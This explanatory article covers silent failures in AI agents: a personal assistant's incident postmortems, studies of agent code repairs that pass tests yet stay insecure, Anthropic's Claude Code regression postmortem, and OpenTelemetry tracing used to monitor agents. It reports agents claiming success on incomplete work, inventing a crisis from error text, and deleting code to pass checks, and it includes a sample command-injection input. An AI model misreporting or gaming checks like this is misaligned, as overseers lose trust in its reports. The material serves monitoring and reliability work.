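The study reports that failures took between 13 hours and 60 days to discover, but neither limit is exact. The study also describes a gateway outage that lasted nine hours, and the 60-day failure was only partly silent. In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS denied scheduled programs access to the disk. The operator worked through six wrong explanations over several weeks, and so knew for much of that time that something was wrong. The search took so long partly because macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the operator's scripts recorded as normal.

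A job that nobody had scheduled was found sooner. The operator had written, tested and registered a new daily analysis, but someone still had to remember to add a line to the computer's schedule. Wu reports that the job missed two runs at 22:30 and that the user noticed after 48 hours. Three small bugs in the tools that should have reported the missing line helped hide it.

The complexity of the code had little to do with how long a failure lasted. Simple faults survived for weeks in places where no tests ran, such as the schedule, the operating system's permissions and the monitoring itself.

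### What the audit of 15 incidents shows

Midway through the study, the operator reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents, but might have given partial warning of two. The operator judged that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

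The zero is nearly true by definition, since a working check that covered a failure would have stopped it from becoming a silent incident, so it is less informative than the reason for the misses. In 12 of the 15 cases, no check had ever covered the kind of thing that went wrong, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped.

The figure of 13 is a prediction by the people who wrote the new checks, but the record partly supports it. Fixing a fault in one place was often not enough. Two days after the operator fixed a missing import (a line that makes outside code available to a program), an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight scripts. When the operator turned a lesson into a written rule and then into a program that scans the whole codebase for violations, no failure of that kind recurred before the study ended. This is encouraging but preliminary, because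 some of those scanners had been in place for only a few weeks. In a separate exercise, the operator planted 16 faults, and the checks detected all of them only after a first attempt led to additions to the checks.

All of this evidence comes from one system with one operator. The operator and Anthropic's Claude classified the incidents, and no independent person repeated the classification. By contrast, Advani compared the categories in the study of false success with human annotations and found 91.5% agreement. Claude also helped write the postmortems and the study of this system, which is a particular concern because the study warns about fluent explanations of failures. Two early postmortems were reconstructed later.

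The operator has published the postmortems and the code, so outsiders can check the counts. The governance software's public package on PyPI, *openclaw-ontology-engine*, lists the same totals of 90 rules, 23 general principles and 14 scanners. Because the package comes from the same operator, it confirms that the software exists but is little evidence of how well it works.

I trust the study's causal chains more than its percentages. Anyone can reproduce a failure in which a program collects its own error messages as data, and the repair shows what caused it. The percentages and durations depend on which incidents the operator noticed. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are missing, so failures may typically stay silent longer than the study suggests.

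### What traces would have shown

The postmortems give enough detail to infer what a trace would have contained in each case if the system had recorded every model call, tool call and delivered message.

| Incident | What the trace would hold | A check that could flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented platform crisis | The failed request, then its error text as input to the next model call | Look for error messages in fields meant for data |
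| Empty replies | The write to the reserved file, then the same reply again and again | Count user messages that get an empty answer |
| Notifications to a placeholder number | The wrong number, if the trace includes the arguments of each call | Compare the recipient with the user's number |
| Governance checks without code | Nothing, unless the checking program also records traces | Flag any check that runs no code |
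| Job that nobody scheduled | Nothing | Compare traces with a list of expected runs |

The invented crisis is the strongest argument for trace monitoring. The final digest contains only a confident analysis, but the trace contains "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where the notes should be. A rule that searches for such text would be easy to write, but it would raise false alarms because technical notes legitimately contain many error messages.

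Kaynar and colleagues tested a more general check as part of a monitor that supervises the agent. The check is ordinary code that compares the values in the agent's answer with what its tools returned, and the monitor sends the answer back for revision if none match. With the whole monitor in place, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a planted fault, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The check might have missed the invented crisis, because the tools had returned text about a platform error.

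To reveal the empty replies, a trace must record what triggered the call and what the user received, as well as the model's output. The output alone is "HEARTBEAT_OK", which is a normal reply to a heartbeat. With the other two records, the trace shows that a person asked a question and got nothing.

A recorded fault also helps only if something acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a close reading of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. This means that about 63% of the 95 runs had evidence that went unused. A monitor reading the same traces might do better than the agents did, but the evidence is easier to find when you already know that the run failed, as was the case in this study.

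A check that only reads traces cannot detect the unscheduled job, because that job never produced a trace. To catch such cases, the operator used a program that compares the list of declared jobs with the computer's actual schedule. In Wu's account, the program found all 36 declared jobs in place during a week of observation, and the operator then moved towards letting it add missing jobs itself. According to the study, a bug in the program later created duplicate entries three times, until the operator stopped it from changing anything.

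The comparison itself can stop unnoticed. A watchdog program on the same system was dead for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. During the nine-hour gateway outage, three alarms failed: a quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. The operator now sends gateway outage alerts by a route that doesn't pass through the gateway.

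## Code repairs that pass their tests and remain insecure

The assistant's user could notice a missing digest or an odd title, but users usually can't notice a security flaw, because the program does what they ask until somebody attacks it. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for such flaws in code that agents wrote or repaired. They ran seven open-source agent frameworks on 150 security-related Python tasks, obtained 1,030 valid traces, and confirmed 170 silent failures in them. They define a silent failure as a patch (a change to code) that passes the functional checks but keeps a vulnerability or adds one.

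All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Aider, OpenHands and Mini SWE-Agent each work as a single agent. MetaGPT, ChatDev, AutoGen and AgentCoder divide the work among several agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. Eighty-five of the tasks came from SecurityEval, a set of short exercises, and 65 came from CVEfixes, a collection of real vulnerabilities that open-source developers have fixed.

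### Four levels of verification

The researchers checked every patch at four levels:

| Level | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| L0, syntax | Does the code parse? | Parser |
| L1, function | Do imports work, is the structure right, and do the available tests pass? | Running the code |
| L2, static security analysis | Does the code contain a known dangerous pattern? | Bandit, a free tool that reads Python code without running it |
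| L3, exploitability | Does the code reach 15 points on a risk score? | Searching for combinations of user input and dangerous calls |

A patch is a candidate for silent failure if it passes both L0 and L1 and fails L2, L3 or both.

In one task, the code built a shell command from external input and ran it. This permits command injection, in which an attacker adds a second command to the input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but kept the call that runs the command. With an invented function, the repair looks like this:

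```
def ping(user_input):                   # before
    os.system("ping -c 1 " + user_input)

def ping(hostname):                     # after the "repair"
    if len(hostname) > 100:
        raise ValueError("too long")
    os.system("ping -c 1 " + hostname)

ping("example.com")                     # test: works
ping("example.com; rm -rf data")        # attack: deletes the data folder
```

The shell treats the semicolon as the end of one command and runs whatever follows. The patch passed L1 because the tests used only harmless inputs, but Bandit flagged the call at L2.

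The patch also scored highly at L3. Input from a web request would add 4 points. Running a command adds 10, multiplied by 1.5 because user input occurs in the same patch and by 1.3 because the call matches the weakness the task is about. The surviving original flaw adds 10, and the length check might earn a deduction of 2. The total would then be 4 + 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 + 10 − 2 = 31.5, about twice the threshold. The score is only a rough sum of warning signs because, despite the level's name, nobody attacks the program.

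A developer could have caught this flaw by running the attack as a test and asserting that the data folder still exists. Tests can check security as well as function. Bai and colleagues argue that better test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate silent failures, which is true when the added tests only check more functions with harmless inputs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 186 feature requests with separate tests for function and security. The best agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. The security tests mostly came from developers who had just fixed the vulnerability and so knew what to test for.

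### From 252 candidates to 170 failures

The first author reviewed all 252 candidates from the screening by hand and confirmed 170, of which 131 contained a clear vulnerability and 39 had a relevant but incomplete defence. The other 82 were false alarms. A second author independently judged 35 candidates and rejected three of the 27 that the first had confirmed, so the count of 170 depends somewhat on the reviewer.

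Many of the failures were silent only because the assumed release process did not include a security scan. The confirmed cases have an average L3 score of 11.4, so at least 40 of them scored below 15 and became candidates only because Bandit flagged them. A team that already ran Bandit before each release would have received warnings about those cases, along with some false alarms.

The 170 failures are 16.5% of the valid runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents leave such flaws, because after the first 50 tasks the researchers chose tasks to get more examples of ambiguous or rare patterns. They also reviewed only the patches that the screening had flagged, so they will have missed some failures. The functional checks also varied in strength. According to *CWEval* (2025), SecurityEval has no functional test cases of its own, so for some patches L1 may have checked little more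 than whether the code imported and had the expected structure.

### What the agents got wrong

The researchers sorted the failures into three categories:

| Category | All 170 failures | Multi-agent (115) | Single-agent (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: a necessary defence is missing | 48.2% | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| Introduction: the agent adds a new vulnerability | 30.6% | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| Inadequacy: the agent's defence is incomplete | 21.2% | 17.4% | 29.1% |

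The most common omission, with 42 cases, was keeping a dangerous call, as in the `ping` example. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent treats existing code as authoritative and edits around it. An experiment with much newer models supports this. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower.

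Most of the vulnerabilities the agent introduced were in configuration, which functional tests seldom check. In ten cases, it wrote a password or signing key directly into the code.

A typical inadequate defence was meant to prevent path traversal, in which a user requests a file outside the folder they are allowed to read. One agent compared paths as plain text. If the permitted folder is `/srv/files`, a check that the path begins with those characters also allows access to `/srv/files-private`.

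Inadequate defences had the highest average L3 score, 17.7 against 10.7 for omissions, and Bai and colleagues suggest that they may be especially dangerous because they give an appearance of security. I find it plausible that they give that appearance, but the score is weak evidence that they are especially dangerous. The researchers' severity ratings were similar for the two categories, with 61% of inadequate defences and 59% of omissions rated high or critical.

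### How flaws got past the reviewer

To find where each flaw began, the researchers read each role's output in the trace and identified the earliest one that showed the flaw. In one path-traversal task, the planner divided the request into reading a file and formatting the response, but left out any requirement to keep the path inside a safe folder. The engineer implemented the plan as written, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it did everything in the plan.

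In 87 of the 115 multi-agent failures (76%), the flaw first appeared in a plan or design, before any agent wrote the code. Agents in later roles seldom restored a security requirement that an earlier agent had left out.

Bai and colleagues report that reviewer agents rarely flagged the flaw in the confirmed cases. As with the personal assistant's unit tests, the sample leaves out the flaws that were caught. It still shows that a design with a reviewer can let serious flaws through, including some of the 22 failures rated critical across all the frameworks.

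A more specific instruction might help. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. These agents ran on newer models, so the instruction may explain only part of the difference. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so their results don't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms.

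Omitted defences made up about the same share of failures in single-agent and multi-agent systems. Multi-agent systems introduced more new vulnerabilities, but this seems to come from two frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, more than from having several agents. Both write files that nobody requested, such as configuration templates and build scripts, and the two frameworks account for all 27 cases in which a design introduced a new vulnerability. Without those 27 cases, new vulnerabilities would make up 16% of multi-agent failures, slightly less than their share of single-agent failures.

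On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of vulnerability, and these cases make up 107 of the 170 failures. The shared model is an obvious possible cause, though the frameworks also shared tasks and much of the prompt text. If the model is the cause, a reviewer running on the same model as the engineer will often miss the vulnerabilities the engineer leaves.

### Recognising a failure and locating it

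Bai and colleagues recognised the failures by analysing the code with Bandit and the risk score and then reading it themselves. Once they knew a run had failed, the traces helped them find the step where it went wrong, which was either the planner's omission or the engineer's mistake. Automated methods for locating failures generally also start from a run already known to have failed.

The security analysis would have been necessary even with a complete trace. In the path-traversal run, the trace contains the request, the plan, the code and the approval, and each step follows sensibly from the one before. Someone who doesn't know about path traversal would think the run had gone well. Neither the request nor the agents' messages included the requirement that users must not be able to read files outside one folder, so recording more of the run would not have captured it.

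To judge a repair, even a security expert sometimes needs to know what the developers intended. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which crashed when given a number and an empty list, and compares two repairs. The developers' repair corrects the faulty check on input types, while a more defensive one rejects every mixture of a number and another type. Both stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the defensive repair also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. The developers' new test for that input distinguishes the two. A trace of the defensive repair would show a crash, an edit and a series of passing tests.

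A monitor that instead looks for signs of confusion, such as false claims by the agent about the code it is working on, would get only a weak signal of failure. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), failed runs contained more false claims than successful ones, but the share of claims that were false was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher. Agents often corrected a false claim a few steps later, or made it about code that the patch did not depend on.

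Traces are more informative once someone has labelled the results as secure or insecure. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared traces labelled this way and found that the insecure agent was less likely to plan, write and test for security requirements that the task left unstated. A monitor could flag runs with none of these steps. It could also run Bandit on every Python file the agent writes, which would give earlier warning than a scan before release. Both checks, though, use criteria from people who already know what insecure code looks like.

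### Newer models and a stricter check

GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, which would probably avoid many of the simpler flaws. But newer agents also write incorrect patches that pass a narrow check. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the program, a crash report and one input that triggers the crash. A common way to judge such a patch is to rerun that input and see whether the program still crashes.

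The researchers added two stricter checks. For security, they generated many related inputs that crash the original program, and required the patched program to run on all of them without crashing. For behaviour, they ran harmless inputs and the project's unit tests, and compared the results with those of a reference repair they had checked by hand.

OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the supplied crash in 97.2% of tasks but passed both stricter checks in only 59.2%. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 97.7% and 56.8%. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's result by only about two percentage points.

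Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the supplied crash but failed a stricter check, 41 added a safeguard near where the program crashed, which left other ways to trigger the same flaw. Some agents did more damage. For example, Buttercup, a repair system built for a US government competition and run here with GPT-5.6 Sol, prevented an overflow in a network-analysis program by deleting the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections.

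The gap is probably smaller for typical vulnerabilities, because Shen and colleagues chose cases in which the correct repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report. Strictly comparing outputs with those of one reference repair could also reject valid alternatives, but when they inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, they found that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the underlying flaw.

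Developers who use such an agent on a new vulnerability have no reference repair to compare its patch with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on harmless inputs instead. This would expose a deleted feature, but it would also flag a correct patch that changes faulty behaviour on purpose. A developer would then have to decide which output is right.

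## Three regressions in Claude Code that internal checks missed

Developers also change an agent's harness, and a bad change can make thousands of later runs worse. A regression is a loss of quality that follows a change to a working system. Anthropic released three regressions in spring 2026 in Claude Code, its agent for writing and repairing software. After weeks of complaints, the company explained them on 23 April in a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The regressions also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API through which other companies use the models.

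| | Lower reasoning effort | Deleted reasoning | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Reversed or fixed | 7 April | 10 April | 20 April |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Checks before release | Internal evaluations, which showed slightly lower quality | Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, use by staff | Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations, with no regression |

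### A loss that the evaluations had measured

Claude models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and an effort setting controls how much of it they write. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort gave slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks.

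Anthropic's internal checks detected this loss, but the company judged it acceptable and announced the change in a dialog box. Users disagreed, and the company now calls the change the wrong tradeoff. A small average loss can also hide a large loss on some tasks. If the success rate falls by 20 percentage points on the hardest tenth of tasks and stays the same on the rest, the average falls by only two points, but a developer who mostly gives the agent hard tasks gets a much worse tool.

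Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. It later reversed the decision, setting the default to high for most models and even higher for Opus 4.7.

### A fault that only old sessions reach

The second regression began as an attempt to save money for users who return to a session after a break. Anthropic caches the processed form of a conversation so that each new request doesn't have to process the whole history again. After a period of inactivity, the system clears that conversation from the cache, and the next request has to process everything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, in which a single message sent after an hour's break in a conversation of 900,000 tokens (short pieces of text) would use up a significant share of a subscriber's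 allowance.

The plan was to leave the older reasoning out of the first request after a break of more than an hour, then go back to sending all of it. The harness instead left it out of every request for the rest of the session. With invented names, the fault looks like this:

```
if hours_since_last_request > 1:
    drop_old_reasoning = True

send(conversation, keep_only_latest = drop_old_reasoning)
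# missing: drop_old_reasoning = False
```

Once a session had passed the threshold, the model received only its most recent block of reasoning. Its context still included its earlier edits but not the reasons for them. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Because the history kept changing, requests also repeatedly missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

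A test that starts a fresh session, sets a task and finishes within minutes never makes the first condition true. Running it 10,000 times would not help. Even a test that resumes an old session could pass if it stopped after one request, because on that request the faulty code does what the developers intended. The test has to continue:

```
session.send("Rename the function everywhere")
clock.advance(hours=2)
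session.send("Continue")              # leaving out old reasoning is right here
session.send("Now update the tests")
assert session.last_request.keep_only_latest == False
```

This is a routine integration test, since developers often replace the real clock with one they can move forward. Anthropic had written code specifically for idle sessions and knew the threshold, so the test requires no guess about what the model might do, unlike a test for an agent that picks a reserved filename. But the assertion has to examine the request, because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may still complete a simple task.

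Staff who used Claude Code could have found the fault too, but two experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers and affected how messages queue. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Once they began looking, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

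Anthropic describes stale sessions as a corner case, but some users work mostly in them. Willison (2026), in his blog post about the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. A test suite with only new sessions would therefore miss most of his use.

### How a broader evaluation found the 3% drop

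The third regression came from an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text the harness gives the model at the start of a session. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect. It also used a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction in its next release.

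Anthropic found that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Ablation suits this kind of fault because an engineer removes one line from the complete prompt and measures its effect with all the other lines in place.

A drop of this size is easy to miss in a small evaluation. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and a new prompt lowers that to 77%. If developers run 500 independent tasks with each prompt, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, nearly as large as the drop itself. They would need about 2,900 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, or fewer if they ran both prompts on the same tasks.

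Anthropic does not state how many tasks the evaluation contained, or whether 3% means percentage points. A company that runs many evaluations should also expect a few to show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models dropped by the same amount. Removing a line that limits word counts also does little harm, even if the evidence is imperfect.

### Why the complaints looked like normal variation

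Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The timing of the three changes helps explain this. Users on the default effort who finished each session in one sitting had worse results from 4 March to 7 April. Users who had chosen high effort but left sessions open overnight had worse results only from 26 March to 10 April. For users on the default effort who also left sessions open overnight, results worsened twice and recovered in two steps. None of the three regressions was active from 10 to 16 April. Anthropic then introduced the word limits along with a new model whose behavior users did not yet know.

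A fault that affects few sessions also barely changes the average. Suppose 5% of sessions lead to a complaint in an ordinary week, and a fault doubles that rate in a tenth of all sessions. The overall rate rises to 5.5%, which could happen in a busy week without any fault. If the affected sessions are the resumed ones, analysts who compare resumed sessions with fresh ones see 10% against 5%, but they need a reason to make that comparison.

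Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic's early replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company then said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. It rejected the charge that it had not been transparent.

### Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files

Some users had more than an impression to go on. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a detailed complaint on Claude Code's public GitHub page on 2 April. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes her as saying that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

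Ben Vanik published the full analysis of his logs as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text. The analysis covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. Claude Code saves these files on the user's computer, so this is a case of a customer analysing traces after the runs had ended.

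| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it may not know what surrounds its edit. In Vanik's projects, for example, the agent inserted new code between a function and the comment that describes it. Such an edit can pass every test, because comments don't affect how a program runs.

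Anyone with similar logs can repeat these simple counts. Other figures in the analysis are less reliable. Vanik wrote a script that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" and makes the agent continue. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before, but he wrote it in response to those incidents. Unless he also searched the older logs, any earlier cases would not have been counted. The total is also uncertain, because the breakdown by category adds up to 149 and the breakdown by date adds up to 176.

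The analysis almost certainly undercounts February's requests to the model. It lists 5,608 prompts for that month but only 1,498 requests, and a prompt normally needs at least one request. Its most dramatic claim, that requests rose 80-fold between February and March while Vanik typed about as many prompts as before, is therefore unreliable. The estimated rise in monthly cost from $345 to $42,121 is also unreliable because it uses the same records.

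### What Anthropic disputed and what the logs left open

Vanik concluded that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and then hidden the cut. The text of the reasoning disappeared from his logs between 5 and 12 March, but each reasoning block still had a signature, which is a coded string. In 7,146 earlier blocks, the length of the signature had correlated closely with the length of the reasoning (0.971). From the signatures, he estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of February.

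Cherny replied in a Hacker News thread, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. He said the setting that removed the text changed only what users see and what their logs contain, not the reasoning itself. But he confirmed two changes that could have shortened the reasoning, the lower default effort and adaptive thinking. Adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, lets the model decide on each turn how long to reason.

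Adaptive thinking may have had a separate fault. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's blog post, quotes a later comment by Cherny about another user's sessions, which already ran at high effort. Cherny said the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, and was correct on the turns with long reasoning. He said his team was investigating. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, but it does not explicitly rule it out.

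The dates in Laurenzo's report mostly don't fit the three causes Anthropic identified, although the symptoms are similar and InfoQ judges that they align closely. The number of files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The second change overlaps only the last week of the logs, and the third came after the logs end. Laurenzo added in the thread that he had been working at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If he did so throughout, the lower default should not have affected him.

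Vanik's estimates also weaken his explanation for March. The median reasoning block had about 560 characters in the first days of the month and about 600 after 12 March, so reasoning did not shrink further while his interruptions tripled. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time, but in early March he increased that to five to ten or more, across ten projects. One reader in the thread suggested that so many agents adding code so quickly had made the codebase hard to work on. Several users who gave Claude Code small, well-specified tasks had noticed no decline.

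The logs record what the agent did and, until March, what it wrote before doing it. They can't show which settings Anthropic's servers applied, or what the same agent would have done with the same task a month earlier. Someone would have to run the old and new versions on identical tasks to tell whether the agent got worse or the tasks got harder. Another commenter pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. If the tracker starts a new session for each task, as benchmarks usually do, it could not have triggered the fault in resumed sessions.

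Vanik's suspicion that Anthropic limits reasoning when its servers are busy has less support. His estimates vary more by hour after 8 March, but the highest value comes from only 13 blocks. Reasoning was also shorter outside working hours, the opposite of the hypothesis he set out to test. Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models.

### Better tests, gradual release and monitoring

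Most of the remedies Anthropic announced are better tests. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the line-by-line ablations. More of its staff will use the exact public version, which would bring what they test closer to what customers use.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer the change that contained the deleted-reasoning fault, along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the change was faulty, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

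Anthropic promised to release changes that might lower quality gradually, starting with a few users, and to add "soak periods", in which a change stays in limited use for a while before wider release. If a company chooses the first users at random, it can compare them with everyone else, since ordinary swings in feedback affect both groups alike. Anthropic could have separated the effect of the word limits from that of the new model by giving the limits to only half of the Opus 4.7 users. Gradual release still requires a measure that can detect the harm, and most coding sessions have no automatic check of whether the work was good.

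The April plan includes much less on monitoring. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, and it opened new channels for explaining changes to users. It did not announce any continuous checks of live sessions. Vanik had suggested counting, across all users, phrases like those his script catches and treating a sudden rise as a warning.

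Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the servers that run its models. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. The first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 in early August 2025. That figure reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how servers share the load. Here too, user reports at first looked like normal variation.

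In 2025, Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first, but that didn't catch these faults. It wrote that its evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Those evaluations may have helped in 2026, when Anthropic could immediately rule out the API and the servers behind it. But an evaluation that sends requests straight to the API bypasses Claude Code's harness, where all three new regressions were.

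Privacy also slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. That limit matters less for the deleted-reasoning regression, in which the harness attached the same instruction to every request after a break and the cache missed repeatedly. A rule allowing the instruction only once per break could have flagged the first affected session from request settings and times, without anyone reading the user's messages.

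## How traces are recorded and checked while an agent is in use

A rule like that one can only run on records that a program can search. One common format for them comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI specify names for an agent's operations and which details to record. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, Copilot in the VS Code editor already uses OpenTelemetry to export traces, while Claude Code uses it to export metrics and logs and has trace support in beta.

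### Spans, identifiers and attributes

OpenTelemetry represents a run as a trace and each operation in it as a span. Each span has the trace identifier shared by the whole run, its own identifier and, except for the first span, the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree even if the spans arrive out of order or from several machines.

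A span has a start time, an end time and attributes, which are named values such as the model or the number of tokens. The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` gives the kind of operation. In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed eight standard values for it. The three most useful here are `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent, `chat` for a call to a model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The others are `create_agent`, `retrieval`, `embeddings`, `generate_content` and `text_completion`. OpenTelemetry later added `invoke_workflow`, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) also lists `plan`.

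These names may still change, because the conventions have the status "Development". Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and according to Wang, that repository had no official release as of 21 August. The database company Greptime (2026) notes that version 1.37 already changed an important name, replacing `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

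OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and may be sensitive. Message text and the arguments and results of tool calls are "opt-in" attributes, so a default trace contains mainly model names, token counts and durations.

The recommended attribute `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens`, which counts the input tokens read from the provider's cache, can reveal a fault. The count would have been unusually low in the Claude Code sessions that kept losing their earlier reasoning.

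### The trace of the order export

Suppose the developers of the order-export agent have turned on content recording. The trace of the faulty run might look like this, with short invented identifiers and simplified content:

```
trace 7f3a                                       span   parent

invoke_agent order-exporter                      a1     none
  chat example-model                             b1     a1
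      output:     call get_orders
  execute_tool get_orders                        b2     a1
      arguments:  {}
      result:     {orders: [200 orders], next_page: "p2"}
  chat example-model                             b3     a1
      output:     call write_csv
  execute_tool write_csv                         b4     a1
      arguments:  {file: "orders.csv", rows: [200 rows]}
      result:     {status: "ok"}
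  chat example-model                             b5     a1
      output:     "All orders exported successfully."
```

The real format stores the "arguments" and "result" lines as the attributes `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, and the model's output in `gen_ai.output.messages`. An operation that ends in an error also gets the attribute `error.type`. No span here has that attribute, because no operation ended in an error.

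The evidence of the failure is in span b2. The order service returned a marker for the next page, "p2", but the agent never requested that page. A complete export would have 70 `get_orders` spans.

With the default settings, the trace would omit the marker and the indented lines of arguments, results and output, but it would still show a single call to `get_orders`. Anyone who knows that a page holds at most 200 orders and that the shop has 14,000 could tell that one call was not enough.

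### From a recorded run to a regression test

The harness creates spans as the agent works and sends them to a trace store in the background. In advice published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, a team that runs agents in production describes sending spans in batches so that no tool call has to wait for the trace store. If the store is unreachable, the agent keeps working and the team loses some spans. A sudden crash of the harness would also destroy any spans still in memory, so traces may be least complete for crashed runs, where an explanation is most needed.

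Developers should remove passwords and personal details from the data before it leaves the harness. The CNCF team cleans sensitive tool outputs before logging them, because people will search the logs after an incident and any credentials in them would create a new risk. OpenTelemetry allows for a hook, a function that can change messages before the software records them. But redaction can remove evidence. If every phone number in the personal assistant's traces had been masked, nobody could have seen that its notifications went to a placeholder number. Any check that needs the number therefore has to run before the masking.

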